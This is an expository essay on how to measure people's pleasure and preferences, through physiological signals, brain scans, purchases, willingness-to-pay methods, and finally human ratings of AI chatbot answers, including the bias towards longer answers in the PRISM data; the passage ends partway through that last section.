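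So the scan is good evidence of pleasure only if the region is rarely active without it, which doesn't seem true of the accumbens. *Surprise-related activation in the nucleus accumbens interacts with music-induced pleasantness* reports that surprising moments in music activated the ventral striatum more than unsurprising ones. The effect in the accumbens was stronger in people who found the music more pleasant, so surprise and pleasure aren't easy to separate here. A harbour photograph with an unexpected detail might activate the accumbens partly because the detail is surprising.

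Inferring a mental process from brain activity also requires an initial estimate of how likely that process is. *Atlases of cognition with large-scale human brain mapping* notes that some brain structures are active in many tasks, and that researchers who infer a mental process from activity in a single study may only be describing the task they set. If they play people their favourite songs, they already have good reason to expect pleasure, so the scan adds less evidence than it seems to.

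Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing activity across thousands of published studies. The Neurosynth database does this automatically, using the words in the studies' abstracts. *Systems-level decoding reveals the cognitive and behavioral profile* used Neurosynth and set the initial probability of every term to 50%. This makes it easier to compare common terms with rare ones, but it means that the resulting percentages aren't the chances that a particular person was in the state a term describes.

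Chan, Boksem and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Signals of Video Advertisement Liking*, used Neurosynth to build a more elaborate measure of liking. They combined fMRI data from 113 people who had watched 85 video advertisements. They estimated several processes, including language, memory, emotion and thinking about other people, rather than relying on one brain region. These estimates predicted how much people later said they liked the ads. Using several processes makes the measure less dependent on any single reverse inference. But its accuracy is judged only by how well it predicts what people say, so it can't show that what they say is wrong.

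### Checking a signal against the reports it is supposed to correct

Other signals have the same problem, because researchers decide whether a signal measures pleasure mainly by checking it against people's reports. If they then use the signal to overrule a report, they are relying on the kind of evidence they consider unreliable.

An experiment can depend on ratings even when its own participants give none. Kron and colleagues note that the three largest collections of emotional pictures, sounds and words sort their contents by how people said they felt. A researcher who compares brain activity during "pleasant" and "unpleasant" pictures from such a collection is therefore using earlier participants' reports to classify the pictures.

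A weak correlation doesn't show which measure is less accurate. In the jelly study, the frowning muscle might have tracked pleasure closely while the volunteers gave careless ratings, or the volunteers might have rated their pleasure perfectly while the muscle also responded to effort and concentration. Either could produce a correlation of 0.30. Measuring the reliability of both would show how much random error had weakened the correlation, but not whether the muscle or the rating was closer to the pleasure.

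Scientists faced a similar problem with temperature. People had reason to trust early thermometers because the readings rose when things felt hotter, yet we now trust a thermometer over our hands. If someone puts one hand in cold water and the other in hot water, then moves both to a lukewarm basin, the basin feels warm to the first hand and cool to the second. Different kinds of thermometer give nearly the same reading for the basin, and for melting ice. This consistency gave people a reason to correct their sensations, even though they had relied on those sensations to choose the first thermometers.

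Researchers could come to trust a measure of pleasure in the same way. They would start with cases in which reports are hard to doubt, such as strong feelings that people report anonymously while having them. They would look for signals that agree with those reports, then use the signals in harder cases, where feelings are faint or people have a reason to exaggerate. This assumes that a signal works the same way for faint feelings as for strong ones, and the results for commercials make that doubtful for skin conductance.

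If several measures then disagreed with a report, he could have good reason to correct it. Suppose again that the woman says the harbour does nothing for her, and that he gives a 10% chance to her having had a positive response anyway. He has three further pieces of evidence:

- Her frowning muscle relaxed while she looked at the harbour.
- She looked at it longer than at any other poster.
- She came back to it before leaving.

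Suppose each of these is three times as likely if she had a positive response as if she didn't. Any one of them raises the probability that she did from 10% to 25%. If they are independent, all three together are 27 times as likely if she had a positive response, and they raise the probability to 75%. It would then be reasonable to think she had a positive response, although this wouldn't show that she had *felt* it.

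But the three may share a cause. If the harbour hangs in the only well-lit corner of the shop, she might look at it longer, return to it and squint less there, without liking it. The three pieces of evidence would then be little stronger than one piece alone. Adding signals helps only if they tend to go wrong for different reasons, but heart rate and skin conductance often react to the same things.

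The comparison with temperature is also limited. The water in the basin has a temperature whether or not anyone touches it. If the woman's liking is nothing more than the best report she can give, physiological signals can show that she answered carelessly, but they can't show that her best report is wrong.

Physiological signals can be useful even when no one trusts them enough to correct a person's rating. Hamzani and colleagues, for example, used them to compare instructions for reporting feelings. Even a noisy signal can help with this, because much of its random error cancels out across many answers. It would be far less useful for deciding whether one person's rating of 7 should have been a 5.

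### Forecasting what other people will buy

Some researchers compare brain activity with sales, which don't depend on what anyone says about their feelings. *A neural predictor of cultural popularity* (Berns and Moore, 2011) is the best-known study of this kind. In 2006, the researchers downloaded 120 songs by little-known musicians from MySpace. Adolescents aged 12 to 17 listened to 15-second clips of the songs in a brain scanner and rated how much they liked each one from one to five stars. The researchers got usable scans from 27 of them. In 2010, they looked up the songs' sales and found figures for 87.

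The adolescents' average star ratings had a correlation of 0.11 with later sales, which was not significant. Activity in the nucleus accumbens had a correlation of 0.32 with sales, but this doesn't necessarily mean that the activity reflected pleasure that the ratings did not capture.

Brain activity predicted sales only modestly, however, since a correlation of 0.32 accounts for about 10% of the variation in sales. When Berns and Moore defined a hit as a song that sold at least 15,000 copies, their model of brain activity correctly classified 80% of the songs that weren't hits but only 30% of those that were. The results also don't clearly show that brain activity predicted sales better than ratings did. A rough calculation suggests that, with 87 songs, the difference between 0.32 for brain activity and 0.11 for ratings would be statistically significant only if the two measures correlated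 with each other at about 0.5 or more.

The sales figures were rough too. Discover's *What Makes a Song Commercially Successful?* notes that they included albums and compilations, although the adolescents had heard individual songs. The article also quotes Antonio Rangel, the neuroeconomist who was cautious about his own wine study. He said "I would not invest in a company based on this" about using the method alone, but thought it might add something to surveys and focus groups.

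#### Newer forecasts

Later studies found similar results in other markets. Genevsky, Yoon and Knutson (2017), in *When Brain Beats Behavior*, scanned 30 people while they decided whether to fund projects on a crowdfunding website. Activity in the accumbens and in the medial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead, predicted each person's own choices. Only accumbens activity forecast which projects would succeed on the website weeks later.

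Genevsky, Tong and Knutson (2025), in *Neuroforecasting reveals generalizable components of choice*, combined the scans from this experiment and from one on internet videos with choices from new online participants. There were 2,956 new participants for the 36 crowdfunding projects and 992 for the 32 videos. The table gives the share of the variation in their choices that each measure from the scanned groups explained:

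| | Crowdfunding | Videos |
|---|---|---|
| Choices in the laboratory | 10% | 0.5% |
| Activity in the two brain regions | 25% | 22% |
| Both together | 31% | 23% |

The researchers also compared online participants who resembled the people in the scanner, in traits such as age and education, with those who didn't. For crowdfunding, laboratory choices significantly predicted the choices of only the most similar quarter. Accumbens activity predicted the most similar and least similar quarters about equally well. For videos, laboratory choices predicted neither group significantly, while accumbens activity predicted both.

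These results support the earlier findings but don't fully replicate them, because the study reused the earlier scans. It also included only a few dozen projects and videos. The new online choices had correlations of just 0.12 and 0.24 with real market outcomes, so the study mostly tested forecasts of what people would choose in an online experiment.

*A Sound Prediction* used EEG to measure how similarly listeners' brains responded to the same music. Greater similarity predicted how popular songs would be on streaming services three weeks and ten months after release, even after the researchers accounted for stated preferences. But listeners' brain activity could be similar because they were all paying attention to the same drumbeat, whether or not they enjoyed it.

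#### Why a better forecast doesn't reveal hidden pleasure

Genevsky and colleagues offer a plausible explanation that doesn't require the ratings to be mistaken. They divide an option's value into a part that most people share and a part particular to each person. They suggest that accumbens activity reflects more of the shared part, while a person's final choice reflects both. Consistent with this, accumbens responses to the same projects and videos were more alike across people than medial prefrontal cortex responses were.

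Brain activity could give the better forecast even if everyone's ratings were perfect, as an invented example shows. Suppose that people's pleasure in a set of songs has a shared part with a variance of 1 and a personal part with a variance of 16, and that eight people report their pleasure without error. Averaging their ratings reduces the variance of the personal part to 16 ÷ 8 = 2, so the average rating has a total variance of 1 + 2 = 3 and a correlation of √(1/3), or 0.58, with the shared part.

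Suppose a brain signal contains the shared part and random noise with a variance of 8, but none of the personal part. Averaging over eight people reduces the noise variance to 1, so the average signal has a variance of 2 and a correlation of √(1/2), or 0.71, with the shared part. If sales depend on what people have in common, the average signal forecasts them better than the average rating does. But a single listener's signal has a correlation of only about 0.08 with her pleasure, while her rating matches it exactly.

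Besides pleasure, sales also depend on whether people want a product, can afford it and have heard of it. If accumbens activity reflects wanting or anticipation, it could forecast purchases for that reason alone. A pleasure rating that forecast purchases less well would not therefore be wrong, since it is meant to measure only pleasure.

Brain activity can forecast outcomes that don't measure anyone's enjoyment. *Brain Activity Foreshadows Stock Price Dynamics* reports that activity in the anterior insula, a region linked to general or negative arousal, forecast when stock prices would change direction the next day, while the same participants' choices did not. This result gives little reason to think that the participants enjoyed the stocks.

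A forecasting study could provide evidence of a hidden response by finding cases in which a person's brain activity and her rating disagreed, then checking which one predicted *her own* later enjoyment. The measures of enjoyment couldn't depend on the price or on what other people bought. The studies of songs and crowdfunding tested whether a group could forecast what others would do, which does not establish whether the group had reported its own pleasure correctly.

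### What a signal can and cannot establish

A well-chosen signal can do the following:

- **Show that something besides the answer changed.** If a label alters muscle activity as well as ratings, it probably did more than change what people were willing to say.
- **Help choose between questions.** A researcher can prefer the wording whose answers agree better with several independent signals, even if each signal is noisy.
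- **Provide some evidence about people who can't answer.** Sato and colleagues suggest using facial EMG with infants and people with dementia. Infants have no reports to calibrate it against, so the researcher has to assume that their faces work much as other people's do.
- **Improve a forecast.** For this purpose, it doesn't matter whether the signal reflects liking, wanting or attention, as long as it continues to predict.

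A signal cannot do these things by itself:

- **Distinguish pleasure from displeasure using sweat or heart rate.** The researcher needs a second measure for the direction of the response.
- **Identify pleasure from activity in one brain region.** He also needs to know how often the region is active without pleasure, and how likely pleasure was before the scan.
- **Show that a person felt what her body registered.** A muscle can react without any conscious feeling.
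- **Put two people's pleasure on one scale.** Salimpoor and colleagues found that some people's bodies reacted much more strongly than others' throughout the music, so a bigger response in one person needn't mean more pleasure.
- **Overrule a careful report.** That takes several measures with different sources of error, and a reason to think that the report went wrong.

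## Comparing what people say with what they choose and keep

The woman in the museum shop gives nothing up by saying she prefers the harbour poster. If she buys it, she spends $15 and has to live with it. Many economists would therefore rather know which poster she buys than which one she says she prefers.

### The case for watching choices

In the 1930s, economists explained purchases by people's preferences or by utility, roughly the satisfaction people get from what they buy. But most of them thought nobody could measure utility. *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024) describes how Paul Samuelson set out in 1938 to rebuild the theory of demand from observable choices alone.

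Samuelson's main assumption was that choices are consistent. If the woman buys the harbour when she could have afforded the squares, she has *revealed* a preference for the harbour, so she shouldn't buy the squares on another day when she can also afford the harbour. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker extended this rule to chains of choices and showed that anyone who obeys it buys as if she were maximising some utility function. Economists now estimate such functions from past choices and use them to predict new ones, but the functions needn't measure anything she feels.

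The best-known objection is that people choose according to what they *believe* about the options. Beck repeats an example about Sam, who eats a whole spoonful of wasabi because she thinks it is avocado. Someone who inferred from this that she likes wasabi by the spoonful would predict her later food choices badly.

The woman's purchase is open to the same doubt. Suppose the two posters cost the same and she buys the harbour poster. She may like it more, or she may like the squares more but believe that their orange ink would fade in her sunny hallway. The researcher sees the same purchase in both cases. He could tell her that neither poster will fade and let her choose again, and she would switch only in the second case. But he would first have to suspect that she was worried about the ink, and the easiest way to find out is to ask her.

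She might also buy the harbour photograph because she always buys photographs, or because the photographer is giving the money to a hospice. The economist Amartya Sen called the second motive *commitment*. A person who acts from commitment does what she thinks is right even though she expects to be worse off for it, so her choice is a poor guide to what would please her.

Even applying the consistency rule requires some information about a person's reasons. Beck discusses the philosopher Johanna Thoma's example of someone who drinks coffee one day and tea the next, when she has an important meeting and wants steady nerves. Her choices seem inconsistent unless the economist describes the second option as "tea before an important meeting". He has no grounds for that description unless he knows something about why she drank the tea.

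Some defenders reply that "preference" in economics is a technical term for a pattern of choices. Thoma points out that this frees economists from taking sides in disputes about psychology. Beck answers that economists could have the same freedom while treating preferences as states of mind, as long as they identify those states by what they cause and leave the details to psychologists. They could then also say that a preference caused a choice, which makes no sense if a preference is only a pattern of choices.

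In *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory*, Hausman (2000) argues that economists should abandon the notion of revealed preference because it is unclear. He thinks its defenders have confused a legitimate concern that theories be testable with a demand that economists never mention subjective states. His advice seems right for anyone who wants to know about evaluative responses, though the technical definition does no harm in forecasting sales.

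### What people say they would pay

Choices do have an advantage over answers about imaginary purchases. *Hypothetical bias* is the gap between what people say they would pay and what they pay when the money is real. *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* (Schmidt and Bijmolt, 2020) combined 77 studies that measured both for the same product. On average, the hypothetical figure was 21% higher than the real one, though in 16 of the 115 comparisons it was lower.

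How much people overstate what they would pay depends on the product, so a researcher can't correct every answer by assuming a 21% overstatement and dividing by 1.21. For direct questions to a general sample, Schmidt and Bijmolt's model predicts an overstatement of about 9% for everyday goods and 28% for specialty goods, which people go to great lengths to find. Suppose people say they would pay $109 for a year's supply of coffee and $120 for a rare print. After correction, the coffee is worth $100 to them and the print about $94, so they value the coffee more even though they said they would pay more for the print.

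Schmidt and Bijmolt found that indirect methods overstate real payments by about 10 percentage points more than direct questions about what people would pay do. In an indirect method, people choose repeatedly between products that differ in price and other features, and researchers calculate from these choices what each person would pay. Many marketing researchers prefer these methods and expect them to be more accurate, because choosing between products is more like shopping.

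Hypothetical bias may well be larger for things nobody sells. Murphy, Allen and colleagues (2003), in *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, note a widespread belief that people overstate values by a factor of two or three. Someone who says she would pay $50 for a cleaner lake may mainly be expressing support for cleaning it, and has probably never had to decide what a lake is worth to her.

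### Making the truth the best answer

Economists call a method *incentive-compatible* if people do best by answering truthfully. Charging the woman whatever price she names would not be incentive-compatible, because she would name a low one. In 1964 Gordon Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak proposed a solution, usually called the BDM method. She states the most she would pay, then the researcher draws a price at random. If the drawn price is no higher than hers, she buys the poster at the *drawn* price. Otherwise she doesn't buy it.

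Suppose the harbour is worth $12 to her and she says so. If the researcher draws $8, she pays $8 and is $4 better off. If he draws $14, she keeps her money.

If she had said $15, a draw of $14 would have forced her to pay $14 for something worth $12 to her. If she had said $9, she would have missed a $2 gain at a draw of $10. A false answer makes no difference unless the drawn price falls between her stated price and her true one. So she can lose by misstating her price but can never gain.

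She can't lose much, however. If the drawn price is equally likely to be any whole number of dollars from 1 to 20, her average gains are:

| Price she states | Average gain per round |
|---|---|
| $9 | $3.15 |
| $12 (the truth) | $3.30 |
| $15 | $3.00 |

Exaggerating by $3 costs her 30 cents on average, which may not be enough to make her think hard about her answer.

People also have to understand the procedure. Cason and Plott (2014), in *Misconceptions and Game Form Recognition*, tested this by giving students a card worth exactly $2 and using a version of the BDM method to ask for the lowest price at which they would sell it back. The right answer was $2, which took no introspection to find, but the method failed to recover it because some students misunderstood the task. A student who thinks she will receive the price she names, as in an ordinary sale, has a reason to ask for more than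 $2. Bull, Courty and colleagues (2019), in *Failure of the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism in inexperienced subjects*, broadly replicated the results.

*The Becker–DeGroot–Marschak Mechanism is not Generally Incentive-Compatible in Practice* reports that sellers' stated prices tended to depend on the highest price the researchers might draw, although that maximum shouldn't affect a truthful answer. The "real" payments that Schmidt and Bijmolt use as a benchmark can therefore also vary with the procedure. In their model, the 9% gap for everyday goods rises to 33% when people have practised the paid procedure first, perhaps because practice changes how they bid.

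#### What incentives can't buy

If the woman understands the procedure and takes it seriously, the BDM method gives her no reason to flatter the researcher or bargain with him. It rewards her for stating her best estimate of the price at which she would be indifferent between the poster and the money.

But she may be wrong about how much she will enjoy the harbour. If she expects it to cheer her up every morning and it bores her within a week, $12 was still her best answer when she gave it. As with pleasure ratings, the researcher can't pay her for being right about her own enjoyment. A bigger incentive might make her think harder, but the women in the poster study didn't seem to benefit from thinking harder about their reasons. She may also want the harbour more than she will like it.

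### Choosing what one expects to enjoy less

People may also choose one thing while knowing that another would make them happier. In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) presented hypothetical choices to 1,066 patients in a Denver doctor's waiting room, 1,000 American adults by telephone and 633 Cornell students. One choice was between a job paying $80,000 that left time for 7.5 hours of sleep and a job paying $140,000 that left time for six. Most respondents said both which job they would choose and which would make them happier or more satisfied with life.

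The two answers agreed 83% of the time on average. The disagreements mostly went in one direction, as these results from the students show. (They leave out students who expected to be equally happy either way.)

| First option or second option | Happier with the first, would choose the second | Happier with the second, would choose the first |
|---|---|---|
| An interesting career or a practical one | 35% | 3% |
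| More sleep or more income | 23% | 1% |
| A more sociable college or a more selective one | 22% | 3% |
| Visiting family or saving the fare | 12% | 5% |
| An apple or an orange | 3% | 2% |

The researchers included the fruit to check their method, since enjoyment should be almost all that matters there. Disagreement was most common in the career scenario, one of several they based on decisions that students called important.

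The students also said which option would be better for 11 other aspects of life. Expected happiness alone explained 38% of the variation in choices, while the other 11 aspects together explained 21%. Adding them to happiness raised the figure only from 38% to 41%, so happiness was by far the best single predictor. But for the choice between an interesting career and a practical one, adding them raised the share explained from 24% to 37%. Overall, a sense of purpose, control over one's life, the family's happiness and social status added the most.

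In all seven scenarios that offered more money, the money also counted for more in people's choices than in their expected happiness. This affects a method that economists use to price things like clean air. They estimate how much extra income would raise people's reported wellbeing as much as clean air does. Suppose clean air adds 1 point of wellbeing and each extra $1,000 adds 0.2, so the method values the air at $5,000. If $1,000 counts for 0.25 points when people choose, they would give up only $4,000 for the air.

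#### Whether these were mistakes

Some of the disagreement came from asking the same people both questions. The share choosing an option differed from the share expecting to be happier with it by an average of 10.8 percentage points when the same people answered both questions, and by 7.4 points when different people answered each. Careless answers don't seem to explain the rest. Benjamin and colleagues surveyed 230 of the students twice and used the repeated answers to correct for random error, and purpose, control, family and status still mattered.

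Only 7% of students said that any such disagreement in their answers was a mistake, although 23% thought they would regret it. This is weak evidence that people knowingly give up some happiness for other things, because someone who undervalues her own happiness might not recognise that as a mistake. In 28% of cases, people also said they would choose something other than what they would *want* themselves to choose. Weak self-control could explain some of these cases, but leaving them out didn't change the main conclusions.

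The 17% disagreement isn't a fixed rate at which people sacrifice happiness. When some Denver patients considered the same choice at three different incomes, about 12% gave a choice and a happiness rating that disagreed at any one income. Among those whose answers shifted sensibly with income, 22% did so at least once. More people would presumably accept an option that made them less happy if it paid enough.

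The study compares what people predict they would choose with what they predict they would feel, since the jobs and the lost sleep were hypothetical. It gives good evidence that people distinguish between "I would choose it" and "it would make me happier", but it can't show how happy either job would have made them.

### What people do afterwards

If the woman takes the harbour poster home, the researcher can find out what she does with it. After a month she has lived with it, so her behaviour no longer depends on a forecast. This is the main advantage of later behaviour over the first choice, and it is why participants in the poster study got a follow-up phone call. But people keep, repeat and regret things for many reasons.

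Keeping something is often the weakest evidence, because it takes no effort. Suppose 40 of 100 poster buyers are disappointed. Eight of them return their posters, as do two satisfied buyers whose posters don't fit the frame. Eight of the 10 buyers who return a poster are then disappointed, compared with 32 of the 90 who keep one. Learning that a buyer returned her poster therefore raises the chance that she was disappointed from 40% to 80%, while learning that she kept it lowers the chance only to about 36%.

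Owning something can also make people value it more, which economists call the *endowment effect*. *Game Form Misconceptions Do Not Explain the Endowment Effect* (2014) reports the effect even among people who clearly understood the pricing task, so confusion alone doesn't explain it. The woman might refuse to trade the harbour for the squares just because the harbour is hers.

The researcher could measure this by randomly giving 100 visitors the harbour poster and another 100 the squares poster, then offering everyone a free swap a month later. If only their liking for the posters mattered, about the same number in each group should end up with the harbour. Suppose 80 of the first group keep it and 50 of the second group swap for it. Starting with the harbour then raised the share who ended up with it by 30 percentage points. The 50 swaps are better evidence that people like the harbour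 than the 80 decisions to keep it, since the people who swapped gave up something they already had.

Repeating a choice is usually stronger evidence of enjoyment than keeping its result, because the person has to act again, and often pay again. A visitor who buys a second harbour photograph for her office probably enjoys the first, but she may also be acting out of habit. Similarly, a company can't tell habit from enjoyment by counting return visits to its AI product. People also rely on memory when deciding whether to repeat an experience, which is why most volunteers in the cold-water experiment chose to repeat the trial that contained more pain.

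Regret comes closest to an evaluation of the choice, but the researcher usually learns of it from another report, which has the same weaknesses as the first. The woman may also regret her purchase for reasons unrelated to the picture itself, such as seeing the same one next door for half the price.

#### When conduct should outweigh a report

A person's past conduct in similar circumstances is usually a better guide to what she will do than her own report. Her conduct is also better evidence of what she enjoys if the report was a forecast and the conduct came after experience, provided she knew what the options were and could easily have done something else. If the woman said she would love the squares but swapped them for the harbour after a month, at no cost and with nobody watching, she probably liked the harbour more by then. Cases like this best support Lawlor's view that people's authority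 about their attitudes rests on their later conduct.

The researcher should give her report more weight if she had little choice, acted from habit or commitment, or misunderstood what she was getting. The same is true when the question is how she feels while looking at the picture, because her purchases also depend on many other things. If she says the harbour picture bores her but she keeps it because her sister gave it to her, the researcher should believe that it bores her.

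What people do later doesn't always show that their first choice was mistaken. A woman who bought a picture of a harbour may take it down after two years because she has tired of it or moved to a house with less wall space. Neither reason would show that she was wrong when she said in the shop that she liked it.

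## Reading people's ratings of AI responses

The woman takes the harbour poster home in a heavy frame and asks an AI system how to hang it on an old plaster wall. The system gives two answers and asks her which is better. One is correct and three sentences long. She votes for the other, which is longer and has headings and a numbered list, but recommends a hook too weak for the frame.

AI companies, and websites that rank their models, collect many votes like hers. Arena, which runs some of the best-known public rankings, said in February 2026 that it had collected more than 5 million. Researchers also collect scores. In PRISM, the dataset with the contradictory ratings of a greeting, up to four models answered each participant's opening question. The participant then rated each answer on a slider that ran from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and software recorded the slider's position as a number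 from 1 to 100, which the participant never saw.

### Two gaps

The woman's vote could mislead the system's developer in two ways. She may not have liked the longer answer. Perhaps she found it tedious, skimmed it, and voted for it because it looked thorough, in which case her rating doesn't reflect her evaluative response. Or she may have liked it very much, even though a frame hung by its instructions will fall off the wall. Her response would then be a poor guide to the answer's quality.

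A more faithful report would close the first gap but not narrow the second. To close the second, the developer needs to ask someone who knows about plaster, or wait and see what happens to the frame. This second gap hardly arises for the poster itself, since a poster is mostly meant to please her. It is also small for a limerick, but it can be very wide for medical advice or for a request that could hurt somebody else.

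Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, gave 480 people questions to put to a chatbot, each with a harmless or malicious reason for asking. One question was a request for classic jokes, either for a light-hearted book or to offend people. Participants reacted best to answers that complied in full, whatever their reason for asking. Their feelings may have been faint because they were acting out motives the researchers had written, but there is no need to suspect them of misreporting. Someone who wants material for insults will naturally prefer an answer that supplies it, but this preference doesn't make it a good answer to give.

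### What people reward

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, an October 2026 working paper by Zihan Chen, Lei Nico Zheng and Di Zhu, uses PRISM to compare what people say they value with what they reward. Before talking to any model, participants rated how important it was that an AI's answers be factual, helpful, well written, safe, creative, open to several viewpoints and in line with their own values. The researchers analysed the scores that 1,396 of these people gave to 29,347 answers from 21 models. They compared each person's scores only between answers to the same question, so generous raters and easy questions couldn't distort the results.

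Length, which the survey hadn't asked about, was the feature most strongly linked to the scores. An answer one standard deviation longer than its rivals scored 5.6 points higher, after the researchers adjusted for the model and the answer's position on the screen. Lists and headings added 1.9 points, while refusals and phrases such as "as an AI" took off 2.1. All the features, plus the model and position, explained only about a quarter of the variation in scores within a conversation.

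The researchers interpret this using the *lens model*, which the psychologist Kenneth Hammond applied to clinical judgment in 1955. A judge often can't observe the quality she cares about, so she infers it from observable cues. The woman can't tell whether the hook will hold, but she can see that one answer is long, has numbered steps and gives a weight in kilograms, and these cues make the answer seem competent to her. How good her judgment is depends on how reliably such cues accompany real quality.

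PRISM has no independent record of which answers were true or useful, so it can show how much weight people gave to a cue but not whether that weight was justified. Participants did record their impressions by rating their favourite answer on the same seven attributes after each conversation. They tended to rate longer answers as more factual and answers with lists as more helpful, though both links were weak.

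### Three ways to measure an attribute

To check whether people who say they value factual answers give them higher scores, the researchers first had to decide what to count as a factual answer. They tried three methods. For each one, the last column of this table shows how many extra points people gave for an attribute, on a 100-point scale, when it stood one standard deviation higher among their own priorities, averaged across all seven attributes.

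| Measure | How it works for "factual and informative" | Average link |
|---|---|---|
| Text proxy | Count the numbers and capitalised words in the answer | 0.00 |
| Lens composite | Combine 12 features of the text, weighted by how well they predicted which answers people found factual | 0.33 |
| Aggregate profile | Ask how factual *other* participants found the model that wrote the answer | 0.85 |

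With the text proxies, stated priorities seem unrelated to ratings. With the profiles, the two are clearly linked, although 0.85 points is small compared with the 5.6 for length. The result for the lens composites falls in between and is not clearly distinguishable from either in these data.

The profile result is evidence against the idea that the link was weak only because people didn't know what they valued. If that were the whole explanation, the link should have stayed weak with every measure. The link in the profile result also seems specific to particular attributes, because on average it disappeared when the researchers deliberately mismatched them, for example by pairing people's priority for safety with a model's reputation for some other attribute.

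A better explanation is that the text proxies measured the wrong thing. The number of figures and capitalised words in an answer was almost unrelated to how factual participants thought it was. A woman who values factual answers, and gives high ratings to every answer she finds factual, could therefore seem not to know what she values.

But each profile averages many people's impressions, which reduces random error, so the profiles might have shown a stronger link even if they were no closer to what people meant by "factual". They also describe a model in general rather than the particular answer someone was rating. The 21 models' profiles were very similar across attributes, with an average correlation of 0.92, because people who found a model good in one way tended to find it good in others.

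Length raised ratings by about 1.7 points more in conversations about controversial topics than in other conversations, and refusals lowered them less. Someone who states her priorities once, for every kind of conversation, can't express these differences.

I find the mismatched measures the most convincing of these explanations, but the study can't show how much each contributes. The researchers planned the test of the text proxies before they looked at the results and added the comparison of the three measures afterwards. A better experiment would ask people about the same features it then varies. Morris and colleagues came close to this with their labelled tables of homes and films, and found much better self-knowledge.

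### Asking for shorter answers

Participants could also write comments about each conversation, and some mentioned length unprompted. The researchers used word-matching rules to find these comments. At least 7% of participants asked for shorter answers at some point, and 24% asked for longer ones. These figures are rough because the rules missed roughly four in five requests, and about a quarter of the comments they flagged weren't requests.

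People who asked for shorter answers in their other conversations gave less weight to length. Someone who asked for shorter answers in half of those conversations, and never for longer ones, would reward the same extra length with an estimated 2.5 points instead of 5.6. The link held for comments from earlier conversations alone, so people weren't just justifying scores they had already given. People's relative priorities among the seven attributes didn't predict the weight they gave to length.

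Oddly, a person's request about length showed no detectable link with the weight on length in their scores for that conversation. Such requests may reflect a person's general taste more than any one set of scores. Even so, a developer who wants to know how long answers should be will probably learn more by asking people about length than by asking how much they value being informed.

People's reasons for choosing an answer usually matched their ratings of it, but were only weakly related to any feature the researchers could count. For example, someone who said she chose an answer because it was factual usually also rated it as factual. This fits the lens model, in which people know their impressions better than the cues behind them. But participants gave their reasons and ratings at the same time, in almost the same words, so some of them may just have been repeating themselves.

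### Predicting one person's choices

People seem to differ in how much they like longer answers. The average weight on length was 0.23, with an estimated standard deviation of 0.17 between people. If these weights follow a bell curve, about 9% of people would rate longer answers lower.

It is much harder to identify those people. Participants had a median of six conversations. When the researchers estimated each person's weights separately from two halves of those conversations, the two sets of estimates had an average correlation of 0.02. Simulations showed that estimates from so few conversations would disagree this much even if the differences between people were real.

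This limits what personal information can add to a forecast. A simple model that treated everyone alike put 65.8% of pairs of answers in the order that the participant had. These are some of the changes in accuracy when the researchers gave it more information or replaced it:

| Change | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| Add the person's comments from other conversations | +0.13 |
| Add the person's liking for particular models | +0.13 |
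| Add stated priorities, combined with features of the text | −0.23 |
| Add demographics and experience with AI | −0.55 |
| Use a more flexible model that still treats everyone alike | +1.11 |

The best personal information increases the number of correct predictions by about one pair in every thousand, while the better general model increases it by about eleven. So a company that compares its profiles of individual users with a crude general model may overrate the profiles. This result applies to short histories, and a developer could learn far more from a person's thousandth conversation than from her sixth.

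*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested personalised models on the people they were personalised for. The researchers invited PRISM participants back after two years, and 530 took part. Each participant talked to four models without knowing which was which. One was an ordinary version of Meta's Llama. Another had been trained on everyone's PRISM ratings, and a third on the same ratings plus a short numerical code that it learned for each person. The fourth received a written description of the participant.

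After seeing one answer from each model, participants chose the one with the personal code 31.8% of the time, the one trained on everyone's ratings 28.5%, and ordinary Llama 22.0%. The personal code added about 1.5 points on the 100-point scale. Most of the benefit therefore came from training on people's ratings in general. The model with the written description did worst, at 17.7%, largely because its answers were the shortest. Kirk and colleagues used fairly small models and didn't refine the instructions much, so a leading system might make better use of such a description.

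#### Readers of fiction and poetry

Stated tastes might be more useful for stories and poems, because people have been choosing these for themselves for years. In *LiteraryTaste*, Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) asked 60 people about their reading habits, then had each person choose one passage from each of 100 pairs of short passages, most of them by human writers. They call these choices "revealed preferences", but in this report's terms the choices are preference reports, because nobody had to buy or finish anything.

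Readers agreed only slightly more often than chance would predict (0.14 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). A model trained on 90 of a person's choices predicted the other ten with 75.8% accuracy. Methods that used people's survey answers about their tastes reached at most about 63%. Chung and colleagues suggest that the survey may have missed what matters in a short passage, that 60 people may be too few to learn from, or that people's stated tastes may contradict their choices.

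The gap may be much smaller than it looks. Chung and colleagues trained the more accurate model in ten rounds, tested it after each round on the same ten pairs, and kept the best result. If a model guessed at random each time, its best score over ten rounds would average about 74%. The real model's rounds would have resembled one another, so choosing the best result probably inflated the score by less, but the paper doesn't show how much less.

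A simpler method that involved no such selection predicted people's choices from their other choices with about 62% accuracy. A language model given only a person's survey answers and demographics reached 61%. The survey answers may have contributed little to that accuracy, because the same model was good at predicting which passage most readers would prefer even without any information about them. The study therefore shows that people's tastes in writing differ, but it is weak evidence that their stated tastes are a poor guide to their choices.

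### The same people two years later

In 2023, PRISM participants wrote a few sentences about how they wanted an AI to behave. Kirk and colleagues showed returning participants their own statements in 2025, and 92% agreed that these still reflected their preferences. That agreement is impressive because the share using AI every day had risen from 5% to 32%. But approving an old statement is easier than writing the same one again, and many people would approve a sensible request for accurate, polite answers at any time.

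Their judgments of particular conversations were less consistent. Participants scored and ranked the four conversations they had just had, and their highest-scored conversation was also their top-ranked one only 69% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Some mismatches were probably near-ties, but people can evidently stand by a general statement for two years and still change their favourite within one sitting. We can hardly expect a forecast of someone's ranking to match it more often than their own scores do.

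The model with the highest score also received the highest hypothetical price 72% of the time. But the model people wrote to first, or wrote to most, was the one they said they preferred in only about 30–39% of cases. This doesn't show that the ratings were wrong, since a person may write a lot to a model because she is enjoying herself or because it keeps misunderstanding her.

### When the longer answer wins

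In the 2025 experiment, each extra 100 characters in a model's first answer multiplied its odds of being the favourite by 1.57. Correcting for length by subtracting its estimated effect can remove part of what people like.

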